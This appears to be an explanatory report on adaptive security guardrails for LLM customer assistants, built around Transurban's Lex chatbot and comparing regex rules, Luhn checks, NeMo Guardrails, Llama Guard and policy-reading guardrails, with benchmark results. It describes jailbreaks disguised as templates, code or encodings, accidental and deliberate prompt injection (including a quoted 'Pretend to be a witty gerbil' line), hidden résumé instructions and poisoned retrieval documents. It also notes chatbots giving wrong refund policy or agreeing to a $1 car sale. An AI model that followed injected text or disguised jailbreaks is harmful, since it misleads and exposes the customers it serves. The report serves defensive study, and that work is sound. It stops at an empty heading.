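# Adaptive Security Guardrails for Conversational LLM Applications: Handling Accidental and Deliberate Threats

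## Conversational assistants, guardrails and two kinds of threat

A conversational assistant built on a large language model (LLM) reads a question in ordinary language and generates a new answer. A guardrail is a check outside the model that allows, changes, blocks or escalates an input or output. Most guardrails rely on rules or training examples fixed before launch, but the messages they check keep changing. Research on adaptive guardrails studies how these checks can change as the messages do.

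Transurban's experience shows why conversational assistants need guardrails. The company operates toll roads in Australia, the United States and Canada, and serves Australian drivers under the brand Linkt. *RAGVA* (Yang, Fu et al., 2025) describes how its engineers replaced a menu-based customer assistant with a new one. In the old assistant, a driver chose "Pay for my travel", then "Pay for a recent trip", and received a link to the payment page. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu et al., 2025), a later paper from largely the same group, describes this menu as a finite-state machine, a set of triples (s, a, s′) in which a customer in state s takes action a and moves to state s′, which has a fixed reply. No sequence of choices could produce an unsafe answer, because every reply was written in advance and none was unsafe.

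Many drivers also did not know where to look in the menu, since they deal with tolls about once a year. Engineers had to rework the menu tree by hand for each new payment method, and too many options would overwhelm people.

The new assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that it looks up documents for each question and uses them to answer. A search function takes a query x and returns D(x), the few support documents that best match it. The model M then turns the pair (x, D(x)) into an answer y. Because x and y can be any text, the assistant can handle questions that no menu designer foresaw, but its designers can no longer list every answer it might give.

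Transurban's chatbot, Lex, has been on the Linkt website and app since August 2024. It runs on Anthropic's Claude and draws on the site's help pages, according to iTnews' *Transurban explores bringing agentic AI to its chatbot*. By 2026 it was resolving 62% of chats without a staff member, according to a company figure in iTnews' *Transurban to run more of its customer service out of Amazon Connect*. Transurban hopes Lex will also act for customers from 2027, for example by ordering a replacement for a faulty toll tag.

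### The path of one message

Yang and colleagues outline what happens after a customer asks, "How can I pay my toll invoice?" They describe the process only in general terms because Transurban keeps the details of its own implementation confidential.

Input rules first check the question, flagging or modifying inappropriate and irrelevant messages. They also redact personal and billing details, replacing them with placeholders before the text goes any further. A guardrail at this stage can also refuse a whole topic or bypass the model. At Transurban, for example, Lex passes customers in financial hardship or facing family violence straight to a human agent. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report from the American research organisation MITRE, describes a milder version, in which the chatbot answers certain high-stakes questions with responses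 that staff approved beforehand and sends only the rest to the LLM.

Retrieval comes next. An embedding model converts the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database returns the passages whose vectors are closest. For the invoice question, these are sections on payment methods and frequently asked questions. The system adds them to the customer's message and sends both to the LLM. A guardrail could inspect the passages before they join the prompt, but the path that Yang and colleagues draw has no check there. Its input rules act on the customer's message before retrieval, so a false statement in a support page would go unchecked until the LLM had written its answer.

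A guardrail is by definition outside the model, so it does not act during generation itself. Developers can make the model safer through further training, but Yang and colleagues argue in *AdaptiveGuard* that this is expensive and can weaken the model's abilities, whereas a small guardrail can run alongside a much larger model without changing it.

After the model drafts an answer, an output guardrail can pass, rewrite or block it. Meta's LlamaGuard and OpenAI's Moderation API are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that lets developers write their own rules for a particular application. Stanley and Lettie add two later safeguards. A person can review the answer before or after it goes out, and the interface can show the customer how far to rely on it. They compare the whole arrangement to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which one slice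 may cover the holes in another.

### What the Transurban engineers were worried about

To find out which problems remained, Yang and colleagues held a focus group with nine members of Transurban's engineering team, including project leads, data scientists, senior machine-learning scientists and a digital adoption manager. The group met twice, for three to three and a half hours each time. One researcher moderated, using prepared questions but leaving room for new themes, and the researchers recorded the discussions. They held two brief follow-up sessions to clear up uncertainties and remove proprietary information. From this material, they identified eight engineering challenges and 22 research questions.

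The study records what engineers running a real assistant considered unsolved, but a sample of nine people at one company cannot show how common a problem is. Two co-authors who work at Transurban recruited the first participants, and others came through those participants' contacts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the findings reflect the company's priorities and that people may speak differently in a group than alone.

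Conversational assistants face both accidental and deliberate security threats. Customers sometimes type in a credit card or ID number by accident, and the number then passes through input collection, prompt assembly and response generation. It may leak from storage, from temporary memory, or in transit if the connection isn't encrypted. Attackers could also tamper with the information the assistant retrieves. In the paper's example, they plant false toll fees, which would lead the assistant to give drivers wrong rates or wrong payment instructions.

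Transurban already had a rule-based guardrail that blocked malicious and inappropriate prompts. Yang and colleagues object that predefined rules of this kind often fail to adjust to new types of threat or to shifts of context within a conversation. They leave two questions open:

- How can guardrail frameworks learn and adjust dynamically to new security threats in systems that use retrieval?
- How can such systems detect sensitive user inputs and respond to them adaptively?

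*AdaptiveGuard*, a later paper by the same group, narrows the first question to new jailbreak attacks. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its rules forbid. The narrower question leaves out both the customer with the card number and the planted toll fee.

### Purpose and harm

An unintentional threat is harm that a well-meaning user or an ordinary fault could cause. An intentional threat is harm that someone is trying to cause, by misusing the assistant or by tampering with what it reads. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security in the same way in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, where safety deals with accidents and security with adversaries. Others use the terms more loosely. Lin, Sun and Shroff note that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety.

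Their analogy shows why engineers need to distinguish accidental threats from deliberate ones. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy channel and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. If noise garbles the message, Bob can tell because the checksum no longer matches. But a checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters messages on purpose and can compute a new checksum for the altered text. To detect her changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. A tool that handles accidental damage can therefore fail against deliberate damage, even when the message is changed in the same way. This report considers later whether a pasted card number and an attack on a chatbot also need different tools.

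The definitions do not refer to the size of the harm. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about the airline's refund policy, and in February 2024 the airline had to pay him back, although nobody had attacked the chatbot. Stanley and Lettie, who studied 52 chatbot incidents from a public database, also list a chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1, for which they record only a potential loss. A customer who sets out to extract such a promise is an intentional threat even if the company loses no money.

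Practitioners rank both kinds of threat near the top of the risks to LLM applications. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published a new edition of its ten leading risks for these applications, with prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as instructions, whether a user typed it or it was hidden in a document. Disclosure typically begins when a user accidentally enters private data. Disclosure's ranking agrees closely with the record of real incidents, but prompt injection would miss the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear-cut cases become public. That may well be right, but the low count is also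 consistent with practitioners overrating the danger.

Deliberate injection does happen. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes research that found hidden instructions to hiring software in about 1% of résumés, with a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025.

Some cases are hard to classify as accidental or deliberate. *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications* (Willison, 2024) describes a demonstration chatbot that a developer built on the documentation for Willison's own software. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied as a witty gerbil. The release notes for one version contained a usage example in which someone tells a model to "Pretend to be a witty gerbil". A keyword search would probably have found nothing relevant, but a search by similarity of meaning always returns its nearest matches, however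 remote, and here it returned that example. The system pasted the example into the prompt, and the model followed it. Nobody intended harm, so by purpose this was an accident, but an attacker would use the same mechanism.

Unintentional prompt injection can also happen without a stray document. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, point out that a badly worded request can override an assistant's instructions, and that a long chat can drift until the model behaves differently without any override. Such failures matter more in *agentic* systems, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examines agents that operate a computer. It defines their unintended behaviour as unsafe action that goes against the user's intent and arises from harmless features of the instruction or its surroundings, so no attacker need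 be involved.

A deliberate attack can also come from someone who wishes no harm. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who deliberately make language models fail, and found that they were driven mostly by curiosity and fun. The sample came from people who discussed the activity openly online, so the findings are limited evidence about criminals. A guardrail that reads only the message must infer the sender's purpose from the text, and the same words can come from a hobbyist or a thief.

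### Counting a guardrail's mistakes

Four measures recur in the experiments on guardrails. Suppose that a guardrail screens 1,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful messages | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless messages | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the guardrail catches: 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful: 40 of 60, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags: 20 of 950, or 2.1%. F1 combines the first two measures as their harmonic mean,

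F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which here gives 73%. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average does, so a guardrail cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything. The published results for AdaptiveGuard allow a check of the formula. Its recall of 95.5% and precision of 96.8% yield an F1 of 96.1%, the figure that Yang and colleagues report. The cases it had to catch, however, were jailbreaks of a kind absent from its training data, which is a narrower class than harmful messages in general.

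Precision depends heavily on how rare harmful messages are. If the same guardrail, with the same recall and false positive rate, screens 1,000 messages of which only 5 are harmful, it catches 4 of them and wrongly flags about 21 harmless ones. Its precision drops from 67% to 16%. Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of harmful messages than a toll company's inbox, so a precision figure from one does not apply to the other.

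### Three senses of "adaptive"

The two questions from Transurban use the word "adaptive" for different things, and the literature adds to the confusion.

A guardrail can adapt to new threats, so an attack that succeeded last month fails this month. *AdaptiveGuard* uses "adaptive" in this sense, to describe a system that looks for inputs unlike its training data and updates itself on them.

A guardrail can also adapt to the application's own policy, the written statement of what the application should allow and refuse. A toll company wants customers in hardship to reach a person at once, while a bank or a school will have different rules. This kind of adaptation may involve no learning. For example, Transurban's referral of family violence cases is specific to the company and could stay the same for years.

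Adaptation to the conversation happens over minutes. The same sentence may need different treatment depending on what came before it, and a card number calls for a different response from an attempt to override the assistant's instructions. Lex can now ask clarifying questions when a request is vague, according to iTnews. These questions give a guardrail more context, but they also lengthen the conversation, which can allow the drift that Chhabra and colleagues describe.

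A system may do well in one of these respects and poorly in the others. For example, retraining a guardrail every night against new attacks does not make it follow a particular company's practice of sending hardship cases to its staff.

There are five competing views on how to build guardrails that meet these demands. The most traditional is that people should write fixed rules, which others can read, test and correct. A newer approach keeps the policy in plain language and has a model read it at run time, so editing the text changes the guardrail's behaviour at once. Some researchers would let the system derive new rules from the conversations it handles, without retraining any model. Others would retrain the guardrail model on every confirmed threat. The last view follows OWASP's advice to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and so to limit what the assistant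 can do and where its outputs can go.

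## The case for fixed rules written by people

Defenders of fixed, hand-written rules value repeatability above all. A rule that looks for nine digits in a certain layout always gives the same result for the same message, while an LLM might not. An engineer can test the rule on sample messages and rely on the result, and an auditor can read the exact line that caused a message to be blocked. Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, makes this argument for loan approvals and patient triage, where a company must be able to reproduce and trace each decision.

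Fixed rules also need very little computation. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails on a simulated household robot and found that pure rules added almost no overhead, trained classifiers added a modest amount, and designs that called an LLM added the most. Chat guardrails do different work, but the ranking probably carries over, since it reflects how much computation each design needs. However, a guardrail's speed is a poor guide to how well it protects. AgentSpec, a rule-based guardrail in the same comparison, never intervened in about 80% of unsafe episodes under two of the attacks.

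### Patterns and the card number

The simplest fixed rule is a pattern, usually a regular expression (regex), that describes which characters to look for and in what order. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a manual for the company's AI platform, gives `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}` for an American Social Security number, which matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. The manual also supplies test messages, including a question about the capital of France, which passes, and a message containing "123-45-6789", which does not. Engineers can repeat these tests after every change.

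Another pattern in the manual blocks any message that contains the word "password", "secret" or "token". Anyone who reads it can see, without running it, that on a toll company's website it would wrongly block a driver who writes that she has forgotten her password.

Card numbers allow a stricter rule because their last digit is a checksum. Scientific American's *The Math Trick Hidden in Your Credit Card Number* explains the calculation, which Hans Peter Luhn of IBM patented in 1960. Take 4111-1111-1111-1111, the sample number in *Control 2.1*, a guide to data-protection rules for Microsoft's Copilot assistant:

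1. The pattern finds 16 digits in groups of four, a valid layout for a card number.
2. The check sets aside the last digit, leaving a 4 and fourteen 1s.
3. Starting from the right, it doubles every other digit. The 4 becomes 8 and seven of the 1s become 2s. (If doubling gives a two-digit result, the check adds its digits together, so 14 counts as 5.)
4. The sum is 8 + 14 + 7 = 29.
5. Adding the last digit gives 30. This is a multiple of 10, so the number passes and the guardrail can redact it.

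For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit passes the Luhn check, so a random 16-digit order number has a one in ten chance of passing. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a rule that reduces such false alarms by checking the surrounding text. The rule assigns low confidence to a number that fits the card pattern and passes the Luhn check, and raises it to high only if a card-related term or an expiry date appears within 300 characters.

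Microsoft publishes the full list of terms, which includes "transaction number" and "reference number", so a driver who quotes a long payment reference could trigger the high-confidence rule if the digits happened to fit. An auditor can discover this by reading the page. According to the same page, the rule ignores reserved numbers that banks use for testing, so an engineer who tests with one may wrongly conclude that the rule is broken.

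The rule fails when the number isn't written in its usual form. If a customer writes "four one one one" and so on, an LLM can read the number, but the pattern has no digits to match. If he sends eight digits in one message and eight in the next, neither message has the 14 digits that Microsoft's rule requires. A developer could convert number words into digits and search the last few messages together, but this would cause more accidental matches. A trained detector may not catch a number split across messages either. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers such a detector, and *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* advises against giving it single words or short phrases, because it needs context.

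The checksum also makes the rule miss mistyped card numbers. Payment pages use it to reject typing errors, and it detects any single wrong digit and any swap of neighbouring digits except 0 and 9. The mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff reported in 1969 that these two mistakes account for nearly 90% of human input errors. A guardrail lets through any number that fails the check, so a customer who mistypes one digit of her card number sends the other 15 correct digits to the model. Without the checksum, the rule would catch her message, but it would also flag about ten times as many random 16-digit numbers.

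### Programmed dialogue

Developers can also write rules for the course of a conversation. Linkt's old menu was an extreme case, because it fixed both what customers could say and how the assistant replied. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presented an Nvidia toolkit that lets customers type freely but keeps some of this control. Developers write the rules as *flows* in Colang, a small language. For Transurban, a flow might have the assistant offer to connect customers to a person when they ask for hardship help.

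Suppose a driver writes, "I've lost my job and can't pay my tolls." The toolkit prompts an LLM to reduce the message to a short phrase, such as "ask for hardship help", and guides it with the most similar examples from the developer's file. If the phrase matches a flow, the flow determines the next step. If nothing matches, the LLM chooses the next step. Either way, the LLM writes the reply.

The flow is fixed, but an LLM decides whether it applies. If the LLM summarised the driver's message as "ask about payment options", the hardship flow would not start, and an auditor would find nothing wrong in the Colang file. Rebedea and colleagues saw this kind of variation when they tested the toolkit on 231 banking questions covering 77 intents. Because GPT-3.5 phrased its summaries in so many ways, the researchers suggested accepting similar phrases as well as exact matches. They also found that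 good performance required at least three examples for each phrase.

Rebedea and colleagues' safety results also depend on an LLM, because each check consisted of asking one whether the text was acceptable. With checks on both input and output, GPT-3.5 blocked close to 99% of harmful prompts and 2% of helpful ones. Without them, it blocked 93% of harmful prompts. Rebedea and colleagues advised developers to avoid relying on the toolkit alone for safety where possible. DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who present IBM's competing system in *OneShield*, object that predefined rules need continual updates and that the matching is only as good as the stored examples.

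The toolkit now supports many kinds of check. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24 describe rules that return "allow", "block" or "transform". Colang still works, but a newer engine can run many of the built-in checks without it. NVIDIA also supplies trained models for content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection. Developers can still write rules that don't use an LLM. One example in Red Hat's manual counts the words in a message, adds a friendly warning if there are more than 80 and refuses the message if there are more than 100.

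The release notes also list faults that no one would have found by reading the rules. When one of the toolkit's services could not run a requested check, it could silently report a pass. The newer engine could also treat an unreadable answer from a safety model as a pass. Version 0.24 fixes both.

### Classifiers with a fixed list of harms

Some harms, such as hateful remarks and requests for help with a crime, take too many forms for anyone to write a pattern for each. Developers can instead list the harms in words and train a model once to recognise them. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) did this at Meta in *Llama Guard*, using six categories, including violence and hate, criminal planning, and suicide and self-harm. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the team trained a small Llama 2 model on three quarters of them. The examples were spread very unevenly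 across the categories, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about suicide or self-harm.

The classifier outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, the categories involved. Developers can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score to choose how cautious the guardrail should be. Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories and covers eight languages, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Llama Guard 4 can also check images but still uses a fixed list of harms, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. An auditor can read the list, but the boundary between safe and unsafe depends on the model's parameters, and nobody can tell where it is by reading them.

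Inan and colleagues dispute that the list is fixed, because the model receives the categories along with each message and a developer can replace them. To encourage this flexibility, they sometimes removed the category that an example violated and relabelled the example as safe. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) gives reason for caution. It replaced the categories of Llama Guard 3 8B with the text of regulations and asked the model to judge compliance. The model was right in 51.1% of cases, barely better than chance, while general-purpose models scored 90.3% to 91.9% on the same cases. The paper attributes this to a mismatch with the model's training format. Data-protection law is also far from the harms the model learned, so a smaller change of policy might work better, though a developer would still need to test it first.

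### Disguised prompts

Yang and colleagues tested how well Llama Guard detects unsafe requests when only their form changes. They took 100 unsafe prompts in plain English from a public dataset and made three disguised versions of each, using templates, code and encoding. Llama Guard-8B caught 72% of the plain prompts, 50% of the template versions, 20% of the code versions and 12% of the encoded versions.

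With 100 prompts in each set, chance could shift each figure by up to about ten percentage points, which is too little to explain the drops. The intended harm was the same in every version, so the classifier evidently depended on familiar wording. Even the 72% recall on the plain version is well below the accuracy of up to 95% that Yang and colleagues cite for Llama Guard, though the two measures aren't directly comparable because accuracy also counts harmless messages.

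The test by Yang and colleagues used one attack of each type and no harmless messages, so it did not measure false alarms. It also covered only the guardrail's verdict on the input. Some disguised prompts might have failed against the model it protected, and a check on the output might have stopped some of the harmful answers.

### When people can keep up

Defenders of fixed rules reply that people can update them. After a new attack, an engineer can add a pattern and test it the same day. In *AgentTrust*, Chenglin Yang (2026), an independent researcher, tried to find the limits of this approach for agents that run commands and use cloud services. Yang added another set of hand-written rules and tested them on actions that had not been used to write them. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but it stayed at 29% for threats to databases and 50% for threats to the software supply chain.

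Chenglin Yang's explanation is that some dangerous actions contain a telltale string and others look exactly like legitimate ones. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief may both run a command that reads a stored password, so any pattern that blocks the thief also blocks the engineer. In chat, "Which address is on this account?" may likewise come from the account holder or from a former partner who has obtained the login. One person wrote both the rules and the case against them, so a larger team might well have gained more than eight points, but no team could tell two identical messages apart by their wording.

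The reply is most convincing for data with a fixed format, such as card numbers and Social Security numbers. Someone who pastes a card number by accident has no reason to disguise it, so what the rule has to detect hardly changes over time. Most misses, such as mistyped or split numbers, are predictable, and people can decide in advance whether catching them is worth the false alarms.

The case for fixed rules also holds where an application can do without a whole type of input. A toll assistant, for example, doesn't need to accept program code or encoded text. A rule that refused both could stop many of the disguises that Llama Guard handled worst, without anyone having to judge their meaning. It would do little against attack templates in ordinary English, which an attacker can reword after each update.

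Fixed rules can even catch some deliberate tampering if the correct answer is known. If an attacker plants a false toll fee in a support page, a rule that compares every quoted fee with the official price list would catch it. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes a similar check that tests a model's answers against logical rules, such as a rule that a chatbot may recommend only products in stock.

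### Fixed rules in current products

Most current products combine fixed rules with trained models. Amazon's Bedrock service offers exact-match word lists and custom regexes alongside its trained detectors. OpenAI's guardrail library has lists of allowed and blocked web domains as well as a jailbreak detector. LiteLLM, which makes software that connects applications to models, recommends its regex and keyword filter for sensitive data that can be detected without machine learning.

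*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* argues that fixed checks should have the final say in such combinations. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns agents that improve themselves, leaves questions of meaning to an LLM but does not let it approve anything that a fixed check has rejected. Salesforce has also given fixed logic a larger role in its Agentforce product. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* presents this as a loss of confidence in LLMs, while Salesforce calls that account an oversimplification, according to Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*

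How a company configures a rule can matter as much as the rule. In Bedrock, a filter can mask a card number before the model receives it, but the log keeps the original if the company has turned on logging of model requests. Microsoft 365 Copilot can scan prompts for card numbers and, Microsoft says, stop processing when it finds one. But according to Microsoft's documentation, the default policy starts in a simulation mode that only records matches, so card numbers still go through until an administrator changes the setting.

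## The case for written policies that a model reads at run time

Supporters of written policies want operators to be able to change a guardrail by editing a document. The guardrail is a language model that receives the policy with each conversation, so a new sentence in the policy can take effect with the next message. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that a conventional classifier is never given the policy. People use the policy to label thousands of examples, and the classifier has to infer it from their labels. Each policy change then requires new labels and more training.

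OpenAI uses the newer approach in its own products through an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. When the company launches a model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it after seeing which risks arise in practice. OpenAI recommends the approach for new or changing harms, and for harms with too few examples to train a good classifier.

A written policy could also cover some cases that fixed patterns miss, for example with a rule against "payment card numbers, including numbers spelled out in words".

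### From the policy to the cited clause

A policy is a list of rules, P = {r₁, …, r_K}. Given P and a conversation x, the guardrail returns a verdict, safe or unsafe, and the set of rules that the conversation violates. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that OpenAI released for anyone to download, a check works like this:

1. The operator writes the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short examples close to the boundary.
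2. The application sends the model the policy and the content to check.
3. The model compares the content with the rules and writes out its reasoning, which the developer can inspect.
4. The model returns a verdict in the format that the policy specifies. In one sample from the guide, the verdict cites rules H2.d and H2.f and adds a one-sentence reason, that the content compares a protected group to animals.
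5. The application decides what to do with the verdict, such as blocking the message or passing it to a person.

The guide also advises policy writers to avoid "generally" and "usually", state which rule takes priority when two conflict, and send unclear cases to a person. Early tests suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words), although the model can give reasonable results with about 10,000. Putting several policies in one prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount, so an operator can't simply add every rule that might be useful.

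Suppose a hospital and a children's homework service use the same guardrail model, and each receives the message "How do I check my breasts for lumps?"

| Operator | Relevant rule | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | H2: Allow anatomical terms in questions about health. | Allow |
| Homework service | S4: Do not discuss intimate parts of the body. Refer the child to the school nurse. | Refuse, citing S4 |
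| Homework service, after an edit | S4, with the addition "unless the question is about health" | Allow |

The model and the message are the same in all three rows. The tests in *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) include both policies that permit language a standard list of harms might flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting, and policies that forbid language such a list would accept.

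### Why a new policy may have no effect

The edit to rule S4 works only if the model bases its verdict on the text of the policy. Llama Guard 3 is a counterexample, since it judged compliance barely better than chance when researchers replaced its categories with regulations. *SingGuard* (Bai, He et al., 2026), which describes a guardrail from the Chinese company Ant Group, attributes such failures to a shortcut that a model can learn when a given kind of content always has the same label in training. The model then predicts the label from the content alone, so a new policy in the prompt may not change the verdict.

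To address this, Bai and colleagues show the model the same content under different rules. They take a labelled example, edit the policy by widening a rule, narrowing it, adding an exemption or changing its priority, and then work out the correct label again. The question about lumps might appear once with the hospital's rule and the label "safe", and again with the school's rule and the label "unsafe". Because the content is identical, the difference in labels can only come from the policy. They also reword the rules, change their numbering and sometimes show only a few of them, so that the model can't rely on familiar titles or a fixed order.

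They tested SingGuard on 2,000 cases, 500 in each of four groups, and compared it with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. The first column below gives the correct label before and after the policy change. The SingGuard figures are for its slow mode, which reasons through the rules before answering.

| Correct label | Qwen3-VL-8B accuracy | SingGuard accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe, still unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
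| Safe, still safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe, now safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe, now unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.65% | 74.15% |

All of the improvement is in the two groups where the right answer is "unsafe", but the totals don't suggest that SingGuard simply flags more of everything. Across the four groups, recall rises from 45% to 66%, while the false positive rate rises only from 16% to 18%. SingGuard still misses 43% of the content that a new rule has just forbidden. A larger general-purpose model with reasoning, Qwen3-32B-Thinking, averaged 70.85% on the same cases, so an operator could get much of the benefit without a specialised guardrail.

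Hoover and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, relied on many different rules instead. They wrote about 500 by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with help from language models, and combined these into 40,000 policies. Many of the rules concern ordinary business, such as "Do not give discounts" or a 60-day limit on returns. Language models then wrote conversations in which an assistant keeps or breaks the rules, sometimes under pressure from the user. GPT-4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because models judge single rules more reliably than long lists, but the guardrail has to learn to judge the whole list at once.

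The resulting dataset, DynaBench, has 61,500 training examples and a test set of 543, which was built with closer human supervision and shares no rules with the training set. When people checked 743 of the training examples, they agreed with 92.6% of the labels. On the test set, the 8-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard reached an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3. The last comparison is somewhat unfair, since Meta did not build Llama Guard to enforce discount policies or limits on the number of sentences. But it shows how little a developer gains by adding such rules to Llama Guard as a custom category, as Hoover and colleagues did.

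In a smaller experiment that isolated the effect of training data, Hoover and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model on conventional safety examples and another on DynaBench. The DynaBench-trained model scored 75.4% on DynaBench's test set, compared with 33.3% for the conventionally trained model. On WildGuard, a test of conventional harms, the conventionally trained model did better, scoring 79.6% to the other's 68.0%. A guardrail therefore seems to need both kinds of training, and the final DynaGuard models use an equal mixture.

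DynaGuard can also generate an explanation of which rule an answer broke, which the assistant can use to correct the answer. When Hoover and colleagues gave these explanations to Ministral-8B, a small chat model, and had it answer again, its accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from three other guardrails produced no improvement.

These scores don't show that DynaGuard bases its verdicts on the rules it is given. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a policy and deleting only the broken rules. The correct verdict was then "safe", but DynaGuard-8B gave it in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for the general-purpose Qwen3-4B and 82% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons first. In another test, reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the order should make no difference.

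Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training had weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies, but their system competes with it. Qwen3-4B's 64% may also partly reflect a tendency to answer "safe", since its F1 on similar data was only 27%. The reordering result is harder to discount. An operator can easily repeat both tests by deleting or moving a rule and checking whether the verdicts change as they should.

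### Adjustable categories and sensitivity

Some operators may want less freedom than a written policy gives them. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) presents a platform where each request specifies which categories of harm to check for and how sensitive to be. A bank might focus on data leaks and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site might turn off the filter for political content.

The sensitivity setting uses the probabilities behind the model's first word, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". The model gives each word a raw score, z, and the platform converts the two scores into a probability:

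p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) ÷ [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)]

The guardrail flags the message if this probability is at least τ, a threshold the operator chooses. For example, it flags a message with a probability of 0.4 at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. A lower threshold therefore catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Wang and Li's labels can mislead, because their "low" setting, a threshold of 0.3, is the most sensitive.

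These settings are quick to change and easy to audit, but they can't express the homework service's exception for health questions. Wang and Li report F1 scores on standard benchmarks but don't test what happens when an operator changes the categories or the threshold. They also say adapting to a region's laws and culture requires further training, which weakens the claim that settings alone can adapt the guardrail.

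### The cost of reasoning

SingGuard's slow mode checks the rules one by one and takes 7.28 seconds per message, while its fast mode answers directly in 0.43 seconds. On the changed-policy test, the slow mode raises accuracy only from 71.95% to 74.15%. A hybrid mode calculates the model's confidence in its first answer, much as OpenGuardrails does, and reasons further only if that confidence is low. It averages 0.67 seconds and reaches 73.83% accuracy, so most of the benefit comes from reasoning about a minority of messages.

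OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. To reduce this, it runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in parallel with the conversation, so the user doesn't have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if it finds a problem.

Using a small classifier to filter messages first gives up some of the flexibility that motivated the approach. If an operator adds a rule on a subject the classifier doesn't recognise, the relevant messages never reach the model that reads the policy. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks where accuracy matters most.

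Li and colleagues try to make the reasoning itself cheaper. A reasoning model normally writes out its thoughts, and every token requires another pass through the network. Their Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) replaces the written thoughts with ten *latent tokens*. After each pass, the model converts its internal state, a vector h, directly into the next input e without choosing a word:

e_{t+1} = Proj(h_t)

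Proj is a small network that learns the conversion during training. The first four latent tokens cover what the user is really asking for, and the next six cover the rules that might apply. The model then writes a short verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 4".

Ordinary training would not make these vectors useful, so Li and colleagues had a larger model write out the reasoning for each training example. They trained LPG so that its internal state when it gives its verdict matches the state a model reaches after the full written reasoning. Without this step, accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points.

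LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy and 77.9% F1 across two test sets. It took 0.75 seconds per message, about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which wrote out its reasoning and averaged 71.1% accuracy. DynaGuard-4B was faster, at 0.23 seconds, but averaged 70.2% accuracy.

LPG's average combines two very different scores. It scored 96.9% on GuardSet-X, where a single rule decides each case and LPG had trained on other examples from the same source. On a version of DynaBench with reordered and deleted rules, it scored 72.2%, almost the same as DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. LPG's accuracy advantage over DynaGuard-8B therefore comes almost entirely from GuardSet-X, the easier set. LPG also gains speed by not writing out its reasoning, so auditors can see which clause it cited but not why.

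### Exceptions and unfamiliar terms

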